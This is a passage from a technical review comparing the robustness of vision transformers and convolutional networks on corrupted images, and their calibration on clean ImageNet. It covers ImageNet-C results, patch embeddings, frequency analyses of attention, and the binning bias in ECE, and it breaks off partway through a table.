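Swin, a transformer, also classifies corrupted images more accurately than ConvNeXt, a closely matched convolutional network. Swin-B leads by 1.8 percentage points and Swin-L by 4.1, although ConvNeXt is more accurate on clean images at both sizes. Doubling the size of ConvNeXt did not improve its accuracy on ImageNet-C.

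Swin-B also has a lower mCE than ConvNeXt-B on corruptions outside the original fifteen. The scores are 38.3 and 45.5 on ImageNet-C-bar, and the difference shrinks to 47.4 against 48.9 on ImageNet-3DCC. ConvNeXt did better than Swin at both sizes on one test, ImageNet-P, which measures how often a prediction changes between successive frames as a small disturbance varies. This consistency under slight changes is a separate ability from classifying badly damaged images correctly.

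Each row is a single checkpoint, however, and a gap of two points between single checkpoints might not survive retraining. The spread among ViTs gives some idea of how much pretraining alone can matter. These are all base-sized networks of the ViT type with clean accuracies of 85 to 86 percent, shown with ConvNeXt-B for comparison:

| Model | Pretraining | Clean accuracy | ImageNet-C accuracy | mCE |
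| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BEiTv2-B | ImageNet-21k, predicting hidden patches | 86.1% | 70.8% | 37.5 |
| ViT-B/16 | 2 billion captioned images, then ImageNet-12k | 85.8% | 63.7% | 46.0 |
| ConvNeXt-B | ImageNet-21k | 85.5% | 63.2% | 47.1 |
| ViT-B/16 | 2 billion captioned images | 85.2% | 60.3% | 50.3 |
| ViT-B/16 | 400 million captioned images | 85.1% | 60.0% | 50.7 |

The best and worst of these transformers differ by almost eleven points in accuracy on corrupted images, and ConvNeXt-B is in the middle of that range. Training on more images did not reliably make networks more robust. BEiTv2-B, which was trained on ImageNet-21k partly by predicting the content of hidden patches, did far better than networks trained on two billion web images. That is striking because, as Wang and colleagues point out, web images may include similar corruptions, which would give networks trained on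 them an unfair advantage.

Among networks trained on ImageNet alone, transformers also have the top scores in the survey. The best, MViTv2-L, has an mCE of 41.9, while the best in the CNN group, a relative of ResNet called ResNeXt-101, has 52.9. But the two models are not closely matched, since MViTv2-L is also three points more accurate on clean images and has 218 million parameters to ResNeXt-101's 127 million. The only ConvNeXt in this part of the survey is the smallest version, with 29 million parameters. The grouping is also imprecise, because MaxViT is counted as a transformer and CoAtNet as a CNN, although both combine convolution with attention.

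MViTv2-B, which has only 51 million parameters, offers a fairer comparison. Its relative mCE is 56.8, compared with 69.8 for ResNeXt-101, so it loses less accuracy to corruption even allowing for its better clean accuracy. But MaxViT-S scores 67.6, barely different from ResNeXt-101. Only some transformers, then, have a real advantage over CNNs beyond their higher overall accuracy.

Better training has also made the old ResNet design much more accurate on corrupted images. In the survey, a 50-layer BiT with 26 million parameters, distilled from a much larger BiT, classifies 58.5 percent of ImageNet-C correctly. The ViT-B/16 that Benz and colleagues tested in 2021 got 58.9 percent with more than three times as many parameters. An ordinary ResNet-50 got 39.2 percent at the time.

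## Which parts of the architecture provide the resistance?

Self-attention is neither necessary nor sufficient for resistance to corruption, though it probably contributes. Bai and colleagues showed that transformers lose less accuracy than ResNets trained the same way, but the two architectures differ in several parts. Later experiments changed these parts separately. In CNNs, a transformer-style first layer that cuts the image into large patches reduced errors on corrupted images more consistently than the other changes.

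### A CNN rebuilt with transformer parts

*Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2022) followed up the Bai study and shares two authors with it. It started from four ResNet variants that, like ConvNeXt, use depthwise convolution, in which each channel has its own filter. The variants differ in the width and order of the layers within a block. All four needed about as much computation as DeiT-S and used the same 300-epoch DeiT training recipe.

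These starting networks had almost the same clean accuracy as DeiT-S (79.6 to 80.0 percent, compared with 79.8) but did worse on ImageNet-C, scoring 47.7 to 50.1 against 42.8 for DeiT-S. The scores are on the same scale as Bai's, so they are probably plain error rates in percent. Differences in clean accuracy or training can't explain this gap, so the architecture is the remaining explanation.

The researchers then made three changes, none of which involves attention:

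- **Patches.** A ResNet starts with overlapping 7 by 7 filters, followed by a pooling step. They replaced both with ViT's first layer, which cuts the image into separate squares.
- **Larger kernels.** They enlarged the 3 by 3 filters inside the blocks to 11 by 11, or to 7 by 7 in one variant that became unstable in training with larger filters.
- **Fewer activation and normalisation layers.** A ResNet block has three of each, and they kept one of each.

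The table gives the range of changes across the four variants, in percentage points. A negative number is an improvement in the ImageNet-C column and a loss in the others. The baselines for the kernel row are networks that already had fewer activation and normalisation layers, and the baselines for the other rows are the original variants.

| Change | Clean accuracy | ImageNet-C error | Stylized-ImageNet accuracy | ImageNet-R accuracy | ImageNet-Sketch accuracy |
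| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16×16 patches | −2.1 to −1.2 | −5.8 to −4.0 | +4.1 to +6.4 | +1.3 to +3.5 | +1.1 to +3.0 |
| Fewer activation and normalisation layers | −0.3 to +0.9 | −2.9 to −0.7 | +1.0 to +2.1 | +2.0 to +4.3 | +0.8 to +3.8 |
| Larger kernels | +0.4 to +1.0 | −4.1 to −0.3 | +0.2 to +1.7 | −0.1 to +1.1 | −0.5 to +0.9 |
| All three | −1.0 to +0.3 | −7.8 to −5.6 | +7.2 to +8.7 | +3.5 to +5.8 | +3.3 to +4.4 |

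With all three changes, the CNNs had ImageNet-C errors of 40.9 to 42.3 percent, slightly lower than DeiT-S, and clean accuracies of 79.0 to 79.9 percent. They also beat DeiT-S on the other three benchmarks in the table. Averaged over three training runs per CNN, the ImageNet-C errors were 41.2 to 41.9 percent. The paper lists only one result for DeiT-S, so it is safer to say the CNNs matched it on common corruptions than that they beat it.

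DeiT-S kept its lead on ImageNet-A, classifying 19.9 percent of the photographs correctly, compared with 11.8 to 14.0 percent for the rebuilt CNNs. Larger input images narrowed the gap but did not close it. At the size of DeiT-B, three of the four rebuilt CNNs did better than the transformer on ImageNet-C, but they used ConvNeXt's training recipe, so architecture was no longer the only difference.

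The results for the variant closest to ConvNeXt show that the three changes overlap. The last column gives the ImageNet-C error minus the clean error, which is the error that corruption adds.

| Network | Clean accuracy | ImageNet-C error | Error added by corruption |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting CNN | 79.7% | 47.9% | 27.6 |
| Patches | 77.9% | 43.9% | 21.8 |
| Fewer layers | 80.5% | 45.0% | 25.5 |
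| Larger kernels, fewer layers | 81.4% | 42.9% | 24.3 |
| Patches, larger kernels | 78.0% | 43.7% | 21.7 |
| Patches, fewer layers | 79.1% | 41.5% | 20.6 |
| All three | 79.2% | 40.9% | 20.1 |
| DeiT-S | 79.8% | 42.8% | 22.6 |

Even without patches, this CNN can match DeiT-S's error on ImageNet-C, partly because it is more accurate on clean images. Its accuracy still drops more under corruption than DeiT-S's does, while every version with patches drops less. Adding patches alone lowers clean accuracy by 1.8 points, but using fewer activation and normalisation layers recovers most of that loss.

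For common corruptions, the results of Wang, Bai and colleagues do not support their claim that large kernels are necessary for robustness. Once a network had patches and fewer layers, larger kernels changed the ImageNet-C error by −0.7, +0.4, −0.6 and +0.9 points in the four variants, averaging zero. Larger kernels still added 1.3 to 2.4 points on Stylized-ImageNet, where local texture is misleading and a wider view presumably helps.

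The benefit of removing layers also depends on which activation layer remains. In the variant shown above, keeping only the first instead of the second cut clean accuracy to 67.8 percent and raised the ImageNet-C error to 65.0 percent.

Bai and colleagues found that a ResNet-50 did not become robust by learning from DeiT-S, and took this as evidence that the architecture matters. The follow-up supports that conclusion but shows that the important part need not be attention. With DeiT-S as the teacher, the original CNNs had ImageNet-C errors of 47.9 to 50.8 percent, and the rebuilt ones had errors of 41.0 to 42.4 percent. Each network's error was close to what it had been without a teacher.

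### Why the first layer matters

Robustness depends heavily on patch size. Patches of 4 by 4 pixels, the size Swin uses, made three of the four CNNs slightly worse on ImageNet-C. Patches of 8 by 8 pixels lowered the error by 1.6 to 2.8 points, and patches of 16 by 16 pixels lowered it by 4.0 to 5.8 points.

The benefit of large patches does not seem to come only from the coarser grid they pass to the rest of the network. Wang, Bai and colleagues also tried a first stage of four ordinary 3 by 3 convolutions, each of which halves the resolution, so that the grid shrinks by the same factor of 16. This version kept more accuracy on clean images but lowered the ImageNet-C error by at most 1.7 points, and in one variant raised it.

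The paper does not explain why patches work better. One possibility is that a single filter covering 256 pixels can average out random noise before any nonlinear step amplifies it. However, the patch experiment also added blocks later in the network to keep computation constant, so those blocks may account for some of the improvement.

A study of CNNs also points to the first layer. In *Suppress and Diversify*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) measured how much each internal feature of a ResNet-18 changes when noise or fog is added to the image. They call a feature robust if it changes little, and the computation leading to it a robust pathway. Deeper layers had a smaller share of robust features. They then switched off half of the first-layer pathways and fitted a new final layer on clean images. Corruption reduced the network's accuracy less when they kept the more stable half.

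Yang and colleagues turned this into a training method that, early in training, keeps the first-layer filters whose output changes least under corruption and replaces the others with shuffled, flipped or transposed copies of them. On ImageNet-C, this lowered the mCE from 76.7 to 72.4 for ResNet-50 and from 53.6 to 50.7 for ConvNeXt-B, but clean accuracy fell by 1.2 and 1.1 points, respectively. For a very small ViT, tested on 100 ImageNet classes, the mCE fell only from 76.2 to 76.1, though clean accuracy rose by 1.8 points. They attribute the larger gains in CNNs to their reliance on texture. The method did not alter attention, so the results provide little evidence about attention's own contribution.

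ViT's first layer also has a weakness. In *Improved Robustness of Vision Transformer via PreLayerNorm in Patch Embedding*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned four CNNs, a ViT and a Swin on photographs of cars and dogs. ViT handled most disturbances at least as well as the CNNs, but its accuracy collapsed under increased contrast. Neither Swin nor a hybrid that puts a ResNet in front of ViT's attention layers had this problem, so attention is unlikely to be the cause.

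The cause they propose is the position vector that ViT adds to each patch. Let $X$ be the patch vectors and $E$ the position vectors. Raising the contrast multiplies $X$ by some factor $a$ and shifts it by some $b$, but leaves $E$ unchanged, so the information about position becomes weaker relative to the content. Swin normalises the patches first, which removes the scaling and the shift:

$$\text{LN}(aX + b) + E = \text{LN}(X) + E$$

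Here LN stands for LayerNorm. When the researchers added this step to ViT and fine-tuned it again, it withstood higher contrast about as well as the CNNs and Swin. The same mismatch arises when contrast falls, as in ImageNet-C, so it may help explain why Paul and Chen found contrast to be a weakness of ViTs. But architecture doesn't fully explain robustness here either. DeiT has the same first layer as ViT and withstood higher contrast better, probably because of its heavier augmentation.

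### Attention as a smoothing filter

The best-known explanation that credits attention itself is about frequencies. Any image is a sum of waves. Low frequencies carry gradual changes, such as broad shapes and shading, and high frequencies carry edges, texture and grain. Blurring is low-pass filtering, which removes high frequencies and keeps low ones.

Self-attention averages across patches because its weights are all positive, so it evens out differences as a blur does. A convolution's weights can be negative, so it can subtract neighbouring values, which brings out edges. Park and Kim (2022), in *How Do Vision Transformers Work?*, therefore expected attention to damp high frequencies and convolution to amplify them.

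To check, they split the features of trained networks into frequencies after each layer and compared the strength of the highest with that of the lowest. In ViT, the attention layers nearly always weakened the high frequencies, except in the first few layers, where attention strengthened them. The small two-layer networks between the attention layers also strengthened them. Attention in Swin generally weakened high frequencies too. Over the whole network, ViT tended to reduce high frequencies and ResNet to amplify them.

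A second experiment tested whether this affects accuracy. Park and Kim added random noise limited to a narrow band of frequencies:

$$\mathbf{x}_{\text{noise}} = \mathbf{x}_0 + \mathcal{F}^{-1}\left(\mathcal{F}(\delta) \odot \mathbf{M}_f\right)$$

Here $\mathbf{x}_0$ is the clean image, $\delta$ is random noise, $\mathcal{F}$ is the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into frequencies, and $\mathbf{M}_f$ is a mask that keeps only the band around frequency $f$. High-frequency noise hurt ResNet but hardly affected ViT, which was more vulnerable to low-frequency noise.

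*Anti-Oversmoothing in Deep Vision Transformers via the Fourier Domain Analysis* (2022) argues mathematically that an attention block can act only as a low-pass filter, and that shortcuts and two-layer networks merely slow the loss of high frequencies. Trained networks do not follow this exactly, since Park and Kim saw attention strengthen high frequencies in early layers.

If damping explained the ImageNet-C results, ViT should have a large advantage on noise, which adds grain to every pixel, and on blur, which removes detail that ViT relies on less. Its advantage should be small on fog, a haze that varies slowly across the image. Paul and Chen's accuracies at the highest severity fit the prediction for blur but not for noise or fog. ViT-L/16's lead over BiT was as large on fog as on glass blur but small on noise, where the smaller ViT trailed BiT. These checkpoints differ in more than attention,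 and random noise has a low-frequency part that could hurt ViT, but the frequency account alone would not have predicted the noise and fog results.

Benz and colleagues tested models on images with some frequencies removed. A ResNet-50 pretrained on social media images was more accurate than ViT-L/16 when the filter let most frequencies through, but less accurate when only low frequencies remained. ViT's accuracy fell fastest when they removed the low frequencies. *What do Vision Transformers Learn?* (2022) also used filtering tests and found that CNNs depend more on high frequencies.

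MLP-Mixer cuts the image into the same 16 by 16 patches as ViT but has no attention. When images were filtered, its accuracy changed much as a CNN's did, which suggests that attention, not the patch layer, makes ViT rely on low frequencies. But Mixer was clearly better than an ordinary ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C, so a network can resist corruption better than a ResNet-50 without relying on low frequencies as ViT does.

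Not all transformers have that preference either. In *Improving Vision Transformers by Revisiting High-frequency Components* (2022), Swin-B and two other transformers were about as accurate as ViT-B on low-frequency content and more accurate on high-frequency content. The study attributes the difference to Swin's feature maps at several scales.

### Changing the attention itself

Another way to test what attention contributes is to change only the attention in a transformer. *Your Attention Matters* (Tamayo-Rousseau, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) trained a ViT with each of five kinds of attention on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Imagenette, a set of ten ImageNet classes. The five kinds differ mainly in how they turn the scores between patches into weights. In standard softmax attention, the weights that each patch gives to others add up to one. Doubly stochastic attention also makes the weights that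 each patch receives add up to one, so no single patch can dominate.

Gaussian noise produced little difference between the five, so the researchers switched to fog. These are the accuracies of models trained on clean images, first on clean and then on foggy test images, in percent:

| Attention | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Imagenette |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Softmax (standard) | 88.6 → 67.0 | 65 → 33.5 | 77 → 63 |
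| Linear | 89.1 → 68.0 | 55 → 21.5 | 76 → 58 |
| Sigmoid | 87.3 → 61.5 | 57.5 → 24 | 68 → 49 |
| Cosine | 88.9 → 64.0 | 62 → 32 | 75.2 → 56 |
| Doubly stochastic | 88.0 → 67.2 | 59.2 → 29 | 75.3 → 63.5 |

Tamayo-Rousseau and colleagues recommend doubly stochastic attention as the most robust. Without fog in the training images, it was about as accurate as softmax on foggy images from CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, and 4.5 points less accurate on CIFAR-100. Its gains were clearer when the training images were foggy too; on foggy Imagenette images, it then reached 75.2 percent, compared with 73 percent for softmax. That is useful to someone who expects fog and can train for it, but training on the test corruption breaks the ImageNet-C rules. The table shows that a poor choice of attention can hurt, since sigmoid attention did worse than softmax on all three datasets. The study used only one type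 of corruption and small datasets, so it is weak evidence about ImageNet-C.

van der Wal, Strisciuglio and Azzopardi (2026), in *Inhibited Self-Attention*, tried to stop ViT from attending to irrelevant background. Standard attention gives every patch a positive weight, even one with a strongly negative score. Their version computes the usual softmax weights $A^{+}$ and a second set $A^{-}$ from the same scores with the signs reversed, so that the worst-matching patches get the largest weights. It then subtracts the second set from the first:

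$$\tilde{A}_{ij} = \max\left(A^{+}_{ij} - \alpha A^{-}_{ij},\ \epsilon\right)$$

The network learns the strength $\alpha$, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny positive number. A last step rescales the weights so they sum to one again. If three patches score 1, 0.5 and −1 and $\alpha = 1$, the standard weights are 0.57, 0.35 and 0.08, and the inhibited weights are 0.72, 0.28 and almost zero.

Van der Wal and colleagues trained each model three times on ImageNet. For a small ViT, clean accuracy barely changed (78.9 and 79.0 percent), while accuracy on ImageNet-R rose from 39.4 to 40.4 percent. On Waterbirds, a test with misleading backgrounds, accuracy on the hardest group rose from 81.6 to 83.8 percent. DeiT-S gained 0.7 points on ImageNet-R. They also report the lowest relative corruption error on both ImageNet-C and ImageNet-C-bar in every model family they tested. The pattern of attention therefore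 affects robustness, but the gains they detail on other shifts are only about one to two points, smaller than the gain from 16 by 16 patches in CNNs on ImageNet-C.

### What remains for self-attention

The rebuilt CNNs show that self-attention isn't necessary to match DeiT-S on ImageNet-C, and it isn't sufficient either. Wang, Bai and colleagues also tested the smallest Swin and ConvNeXt models, Swin-T and ConvNeXt-T, which have similar training recipes and computing needs. Swin-T had an ImageNet-C error of 48.4 percent, no better than some of the starting CNNs, while ConvNeXt-T had 41.6 percent. Swin-T also did worse than DeiT-S, even though it was 1.6 points more accurate on clean images. Swin-T's small patches may be one reason. Among the larger models pretrained on ImageNet-21k, however, Swin was ahead of ConvNeXt.

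The best evidence that attention contributes to robustness comes from adding it to CNNs. Bai and colleagues' hybrid also suggested this, though not on common corruptions. Park and Kim replaced a few convolution blocks in a ResNet-50 with attention restricted to small windows, mostly at the ends of the network's stages. The new network was more accurate on CIFAR-100 than the CNNs they compared it with, and more robust on the corrupted version of the dataset. The same approach improved ResNet on ImageNet and ImageNet-C. However, using two or more attention blocks in the third stage lowered accuracy on CIFAR-100.

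Park and Kim also tested whether attention needs a long range. On CIFAR-100, a ViT whose attention covered only 5 by 5 neighbourhoods had a lower test error than one with attention over the whole 8 by 8 grid. Shrinking the neighbourhood to 3 by 3 left the error on clean images about the same but made the network much less robust to corruption. They conclude that attention helps because its weights depend on the image, not because of its long range. They also note that a fixed 2 by 2 blur inside a CNN improves both accuracy and robustness, so part of attention's benefit may come from ordinary smoothing, which a CNN can do without attention.

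## Are transformers overconfident or underconfident on clean images?

On clean ImageNet images, some transformer checkpoints are underconfident by more than ten percentage points, some are close to calibrated, and some are overconfident. ConvNeXt, a CNN, is underconfident in all three studies that report the direction of miscalibration for its ordinary supervised version. Whether a model is overconfident or underconfident seems to depend more on how it was trained than on whether it uses convolution or self-attention.

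The evidence comes mainly from five studies. The largest is by Minderer and colleagues, who fitted temperatures on 10,000 of the 50,000 validation images and measured calibration on the other 40,000. Kim and colleagues drew reliability diagrams for pretrained weights from PyTorch and computed the signed error. Pinto and colleagues measured calibration alongside robustness, as did Vishniakov and colleagues.

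The fifth study, *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025), compared three older networks (ResNet-50 and the transformers ViT-B/16 and Swin) with three newer ones (ConvNeXt-B and the transformers BEiT-B/16 and EVA-S/14). BEiT and EVA learn to predict hidden parts of images before they learn labels. Hekler and colleagues found all three newer networks underconfident and describe the older ones as typically overconfident.

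| Study | Checkpoint | Pretraining data | Accuracy | ECE | Direction | Bins |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Minderer and colleagues | A smaller ViT | Large labelled datasets | 80.6% | 1.0% | Most models slightly overconfident | 100 |
| Minderer and colleagues | A larger ViT | Large labelled datasets | 88.2% | 1.7% | Most models slightly overconfident | 100 |
| Kim and colleagues | ViT-B/16, Swin-T | None beyond ImageNet | – | sECE above zero | Underconfident | Not stated |
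| Kim and colleagues | ResNet-50, MobileNetV2 | None beyond ImageNet | – | sECE below zero | Overconfident | Not stated |
| Kim and colleagues | DeiT-Ti | None beyond ImageNet | – | 11.6% | Underconfident | Not stated |
| Pinto and colleagues | ViT-B/16 | ImageNet-21k | 78.0% | 1.4% | Not stated | Not stated |
| Pinto and colleagues | Swin-B | ImageNet-21k | 84.7% | 8.4% | Not stated | Not stated |
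| Pinto and colleagues | ConvNeXt-B | ImageNet-21k | 85.5% | 2.9% | Not stated | Not stated |
| Vishniakov and colleagues | ViT-B/16 (DeiT III) | ImageNet-21k | 85.5% | 4.3% | Slightly underconfident | 15 |
| Vishniakov and colleagues | ConvNeXt-B | ImageNet-21k | 85.5% | 2.5% | Slightly underconfident | 15 |
| Vishniakov and colleagues | ViT-B/16 (CLIP) | 400 million captioned images | 67.0% | 7.3% | Overconfident | 15 |
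| Vishniakov and colleagues | ConvNeXt-B (CLIP) | 400 million captioned images | 66.3% | 8.5% | Overconfident | 15 |
| Hekler and colleagues | ViT-B/16 | ImageNet-21k | 81.8% | 3.8% | Overconfident, as an older network | 15 |
| Hekler and colleagues | ConvNeXt-B | ImageNet-21k | 86.2% | 9.4% | Underconfident | 15 |

The evidence for some of these entries is weaker than for others. Minderer and colleagues give the two ViT figures in a comparison of costs and do not say whether they were measured before or after temperature scaling. Vishniakov and colleagues call their supervised models slightly underconfident in general, but their detailed evidence comes from ImageNet-R, a set of paintings and other renditions.

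### The direction depends on the checkpoint

The ViT-B/16 versions in the table cover most of the range of results, with accuracies from 67.0 to 85.5 percent and ECEs from 1.4 to 7.3 percent. Kim and colleagues found their version underconfident, while Hekler and colleagues classed theirs as overconfident. The two checkpoints have the same architecture, but PyTorch's was trained only on ImageNet and the other was pretrained on ImageNet-21k.

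The contrast Kim and colleagues drew between two transformers and two CNNs therefore holds for those four sets of weights, and it also held for other sizes and versions of the same networks. It doesn't extend to all CNNs. In their appendix, ConvNeXt-T, the smallest ConvNeXt, behaved like the transformers even though it has no attention.

The same appendix has a second counterexample. DeiT-Ti, a very small transformer, has an ECE of 11.60 percent and an sECE of +11.60 percent, so it is underconfident across essentially its whole range of confidence. A version of DeiT-Ti that learned from a CNN teacher is overconfident. Both versions are transformers without convolutions, so changing what the network learns from was enough to turn underconfidence into overconfidence.

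Vishniakov and colleagues provide the cleanest comparison, testing a ViT and a ConvNeXt with both supervised and CLIP training. Both architectures were slightly underconfident after supervised training and clearly overconfident after CLIP training, which favours training over architecture as the explanation. However, the two kinds of training differed in more than the loss function. The CLIP models were not fine-tuned on ImageNet and classified images by matching them with class names. Their accuracy was also more than 18 points lower.

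Calibration also varies among CLIP models. Minderer and colleagues used OpenAI's original weights and found CLIP well calibrated for its accuracy. Vishniakov and colleagues used weights from OpenCLIP, an open version of the same method, and think this explains their different result. Their larger CLIP models, trained on two billion captioned images, had much lower calibration errors, at 3.0 percent for a large ViT and 1.7 percent for a large ConvNeXt. Because size and training data changed together, it is unclear which helped.

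Pinto and colleagues do not report whether their networks were overconfident or underconfident, but their results on ImageNetV2, a newly collected and harder set of photographs, suggest an answer. Accuracy usually falls more than confidence on harder images, which worsens an overconfident network's calibration but can improve an underconfident network's by bringing its accuracy closer to its confidence. Swin-B's ECE fell from 8.4 percent on the ordinary validation images to 4.9 percent on ImageNetV2, even though its accuracy dropped by ten points. It was therefore probably underconfident on the ordinary images, like the smaller Swin-T that Kim and colleagues tested. The ECE of BiT R101x3 rose from 7.6 to 14.4 percent, as one would expect from an overconfident CNN.

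Minderer and colleagues had already found strong underconfidence in a CNN family in 2021. EfficientNet-NoisyStudent was the only strongly underconfident family in their study, and the only one trained with label smoothing. Comparing it only with ViT, which was not strongly underconfident, would have suggested that underconfidence is a trait of CNNs rather than transformers.

### How the bins affect ECE

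Some differences between studies may come from how calibration is measured. Computing ECE requires sorting predictions into bins, which can make the result too high or too low.

The first distortion makes ECE too low because a wide bin can contain both overconfident and underconfident predictions, whose errors cancel out. In the earlier example of 100 images, putting both groups in one bin would lower ECE from 0.10 to 0.02.

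The second distortion makes ECE too high. Each bin holds a limited number of images, so its measured accuracy differs from its true accuracy by chance. ECE takes the absolute value of every gap, so chance errors in opposite directions add up instead of cancelling. Using more bins leaves fewer images in each, which makes the chance errors larger.

Minderer and colleagues show that this second distortion depends on accuracy. They work with squared gaps, which are easier to handle mathematically than absolute ones. For the images in one bin, let $A$ be 1 if the prediction is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let $C$ be the confidence. The bin has $n_i$ images, true accuracy $\alpha_i$ and true average confidence $\gamma_i$. With $\bar{A}_i$ and $\bar{C}_i$ for the measured averages, the expected squared gap is

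$$\mathbb{E}\left[(\bar{A}_i - \bar{C}_i)^2\right] = (\alpha_i - \gamma_i)^2 + \frac{1}{n_i}\left(\text{Var}[A] + \text{Var}[C] - 2\,\text{Cov}[A, C]\right).$$

The first term is the true squared gap, and the second is the bias. The variance of $A$ is $\alpha_i(1-\alpha_i)$, which is 0.25 at an accuracy of 50 percent but only 0.0475 at 95 percent. The bias is therefore smaller for a more accurate classifier, as long as its accuracy is above one half. The bias shrinks further if the classifier tends to be more confident when it is right, because that raises the covariance.

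Even a perfectly calibrated classifier will show gaps between confidence and accuracy by chance. If it is tested on 40,000 images in 100 equal-mass bins of 400 images each, the average gap will be about 2.0 points in a bin with a true accuracy of 60 percent and about 0.9 points in a bin with a true accuracy of 95 percent. With 15 bins, these gaps shrink to about 0.8 and 0.3 points.

With 100 bins, even a perfectly calibrated network can have an ECE of around one percent. The two ViTs have ECEs near that value, at 1.0 and 1.7 percent. This is good evidence that both are well calibrated, but the difference between them is weak evidence that the smaller network is better calibrated than the larger one.

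The bias can even reverse a conclusion. Minderer and colleagues plotted ECE against classification error for a large set of BiT models after temperature scaling and found a nearly straight line, but the number of bins determined whether it sloped up or down. With many bins, ECE is biased upward more for less accurate models, so they look worse calibrated.

The ranking of models by ECE sometimes changed with the choice of bins, so the researchers also identified the models that no other model beat on both accuracy and ECE. This group rarely changed with the choice of bins. The researchers also checked the likelihood of the true labels and the Brier score (the squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer), neither of which needs bins. The relationships between model families stayed largely the same.

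Another reason to give small differences in ECE little weight is that they can reverse between studies. Pinto and colleagues report 2.9, 2.3 and 2.4 percent for the base, large and extra-large ConvNeXt, while Vishniakov and colleagues report 2.5, 2.9 and 3.1 percent. All six values are low, but the base network is the worst calibrated in the first study and the best in the second, even though both studies describe the same pretraining and fine-tuning data.

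In Pinto and colleagues' results, ECE doesn't consistently fall as networks within a family grow, although they state that it typically does. It falls from Swin-B to Swin-L but rises slightly from ViT-B/16 to ViT-L/16, and in BiT it rises from 3.5 percent for the smallest network to 9.4 percent for the largest.

### Why do the figures for ConvNeXt-B disagree?

The largest disagreement is over ConvNeXt-B, for which Pinto and colleagues report an ECE of 2.9 percent and Hekler and colleagues report 9.4 percent. Differences in the ECE bins, image preprocessing or model weights could explain the gap.

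The bins can't explain it. However one chooses them, the gap between overall accuracy and average confidence is never larger than ECE:

$$\left|\text{accuracy} - \text{average confidence}\right| \le \text{ECE}$$

The ConvNeXt-B that Pinto and colleagues tested had 85.5 percent accuracy, so its average confidence must have been between 82.7 and 88.4 percent. Hekler and colleagues describe theirs as systematically underconfident. If nearly all its bins err in that direction, its average confidence was close to 86.2 minus 9.4, or about 77 percent. The two networks therefore did differ in average confidence, by about six points or more.

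Other evidence supports this. Hekler and colleagues found the same pattern with 25 and 50 bins. Vishniakov and colleagues got 2.5 percent with 15 bins, the same number Hekler and colleagues used in their main analysis. Hekler and colleagues describe their bins as equal-mass in one place and equally spaced in another, but this inconsistency can't account for the difference.

Pinto and colleagues found that BiT's calibration and accuracy both changed when they prepared images with the settings recommended by timm, a widely used library of trained image classifiers, instead of the standard settings.

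| Model | Accuracy, standard settings | ECE, standard settings | Accuracy, timm settings | ECE, timm settings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BiT R50x1 | 74.0% | 3.5% | 80.1% | 1.6% |
| BiT R101x1 | 75.9% | 5.1% | 82.0% | 1.2% |
| BiT R101x3 | 78.2% | 7.6% | 84.2% | 3.8% |
| BiT R152x4 | 78.2% | 9.4% | 84.5% | 6.3% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 85.5% | 2.9% | 85.5% | 2.9% |
| ViT-B/16 | 78.0% | 1.4% | 77.9% | 1.4% |
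| Swin-B | 84.7% | 8.4% | 84.8% | 8.5% |

Most of BiT's apparent miscalibration disappears in three of these four models, which helps explain why Minderer and colleagues found BiT well calibrated. With the recommended settings, BiT R101x1 has a lower ECE and higher accuracy than ViT-B/16. Using only the standard settings would have given misleading results for CNNs.

The appendix is less informative about ConvNeXt-B. The network's accuracy and ECE are identical to two decimal places under both procedures, so they were presumably the same procedure for this network, and the test doesn't rule out an effect of other settings.

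Hekler and colleagues also took their networks from timm, possibly with newer settings. Hugging Face's *Model card for convnext_xlarge.fb_in22k_ft_in1k*, which covers a larger ConvNeXt with the same type of pretraining, lists 224-pixel images for training and 288-pixel images for testing. Larger test images could help explain why the ConvNeXt-B in the later study is 0.7 points more accurate, but they seem unlikely to triple ECE. In tests by Pinto and colleagues, a ConvNeXt-B fine-tuned on 384-pixel images had an accuracy of 86.5 percent and an ECE of only 3.2 percent. This is not an exact test, because that network had adapted to the larger images.

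The remaining possible explanation is that the studies used different weights. Both describe a ConvNeXt-B pretrained on ImageNet-21k and fine-tuned on ImageNet, but several checkpoints are called ConvNeXt-B. For example, Hugging Face's *Fastest timm models > 86% ImageNet-1k Top-1* includes one that was first trained with CLIP on captioned web images. Pinto and colleagues also tested a ConvNeXt-B trained on ImageNet alone, which had an accuracy of 83.7 percent and an ECE of 3.3 percent.

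Hekler and colleagues set aside a random tenth of the validation images, but that would typically shift accuracy by only about 0.05 points, too little to explain the difference. Either the weights or the image processing must have differed, but the published descriptions don't show which, so the disagreement remains unexplained.

This discrepancy should be easy to resolve, because the public dataset *Data for "Beyond Overconfidence"* (2025) contains the networks' raw scores for the ImageNet images, in files named after the exact timm checkpoints. Anyone can use it to identify the weights, recompute the average confidence and run the same checkpoint with different image settings. Until someone does, 2.5 to 2.9 percent is the better estimate for the usual ConvNeXt-B, because two studies found it independently.

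A smaller conflict concerns ViT-B/16, with 1.4 percent in one study and 3.8 percent in the other. The checkpoints almost certainly differ, because their accuracies are 78.0 and 81.8 percent. Pinto and colleagues list ImageNet-21k as the pretraining data for theirs, which has the 78.0 percent accuracy. But that is almost exactly the 77.9 percent that Dosovitskiy and colleagues reported for a ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet alone, and well below the 84.0 percent they reported with ImageNet-21k. The listed pretraining data may be wrong for this network.

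### Which differences survive temperature scaling?

Much of the variation in calibration between checkpoints is general overconfidence or underconfidence, which temperature scaling can correct. The differences that remain after scaling are better evidence of lasting properties of the networks.

Minderer and colleagues found that the calibration results for ViT, MLP-Mixer and BiT overlapped before temperature scaling but separated clearly afterwards. At any given accuracy, ViT was then better calibrated than BiT. SimCLR, a ResNet pretrained without labels, and ResNeXt-WSL, a CNN pretrained on social media hashtags, were generally worse calibrated than BiT.

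Network size didn't explain the separation between families. In most families, larger networks were more accurate but had a somewhat higher ECE, so no size of BiT matched ViT's combination of accuracy and ECE. The exception was ResNeXt-WSL, where larger networks had both higher accuracy and lower ECE.

The amount of pretraining data didn't explain it either. These are the ECEs of two BiT models after temperature scaling:

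| Model | ImageNet (1.3 million images) | ImageNet-21k (13 million) | JFT-300M (300 million) |
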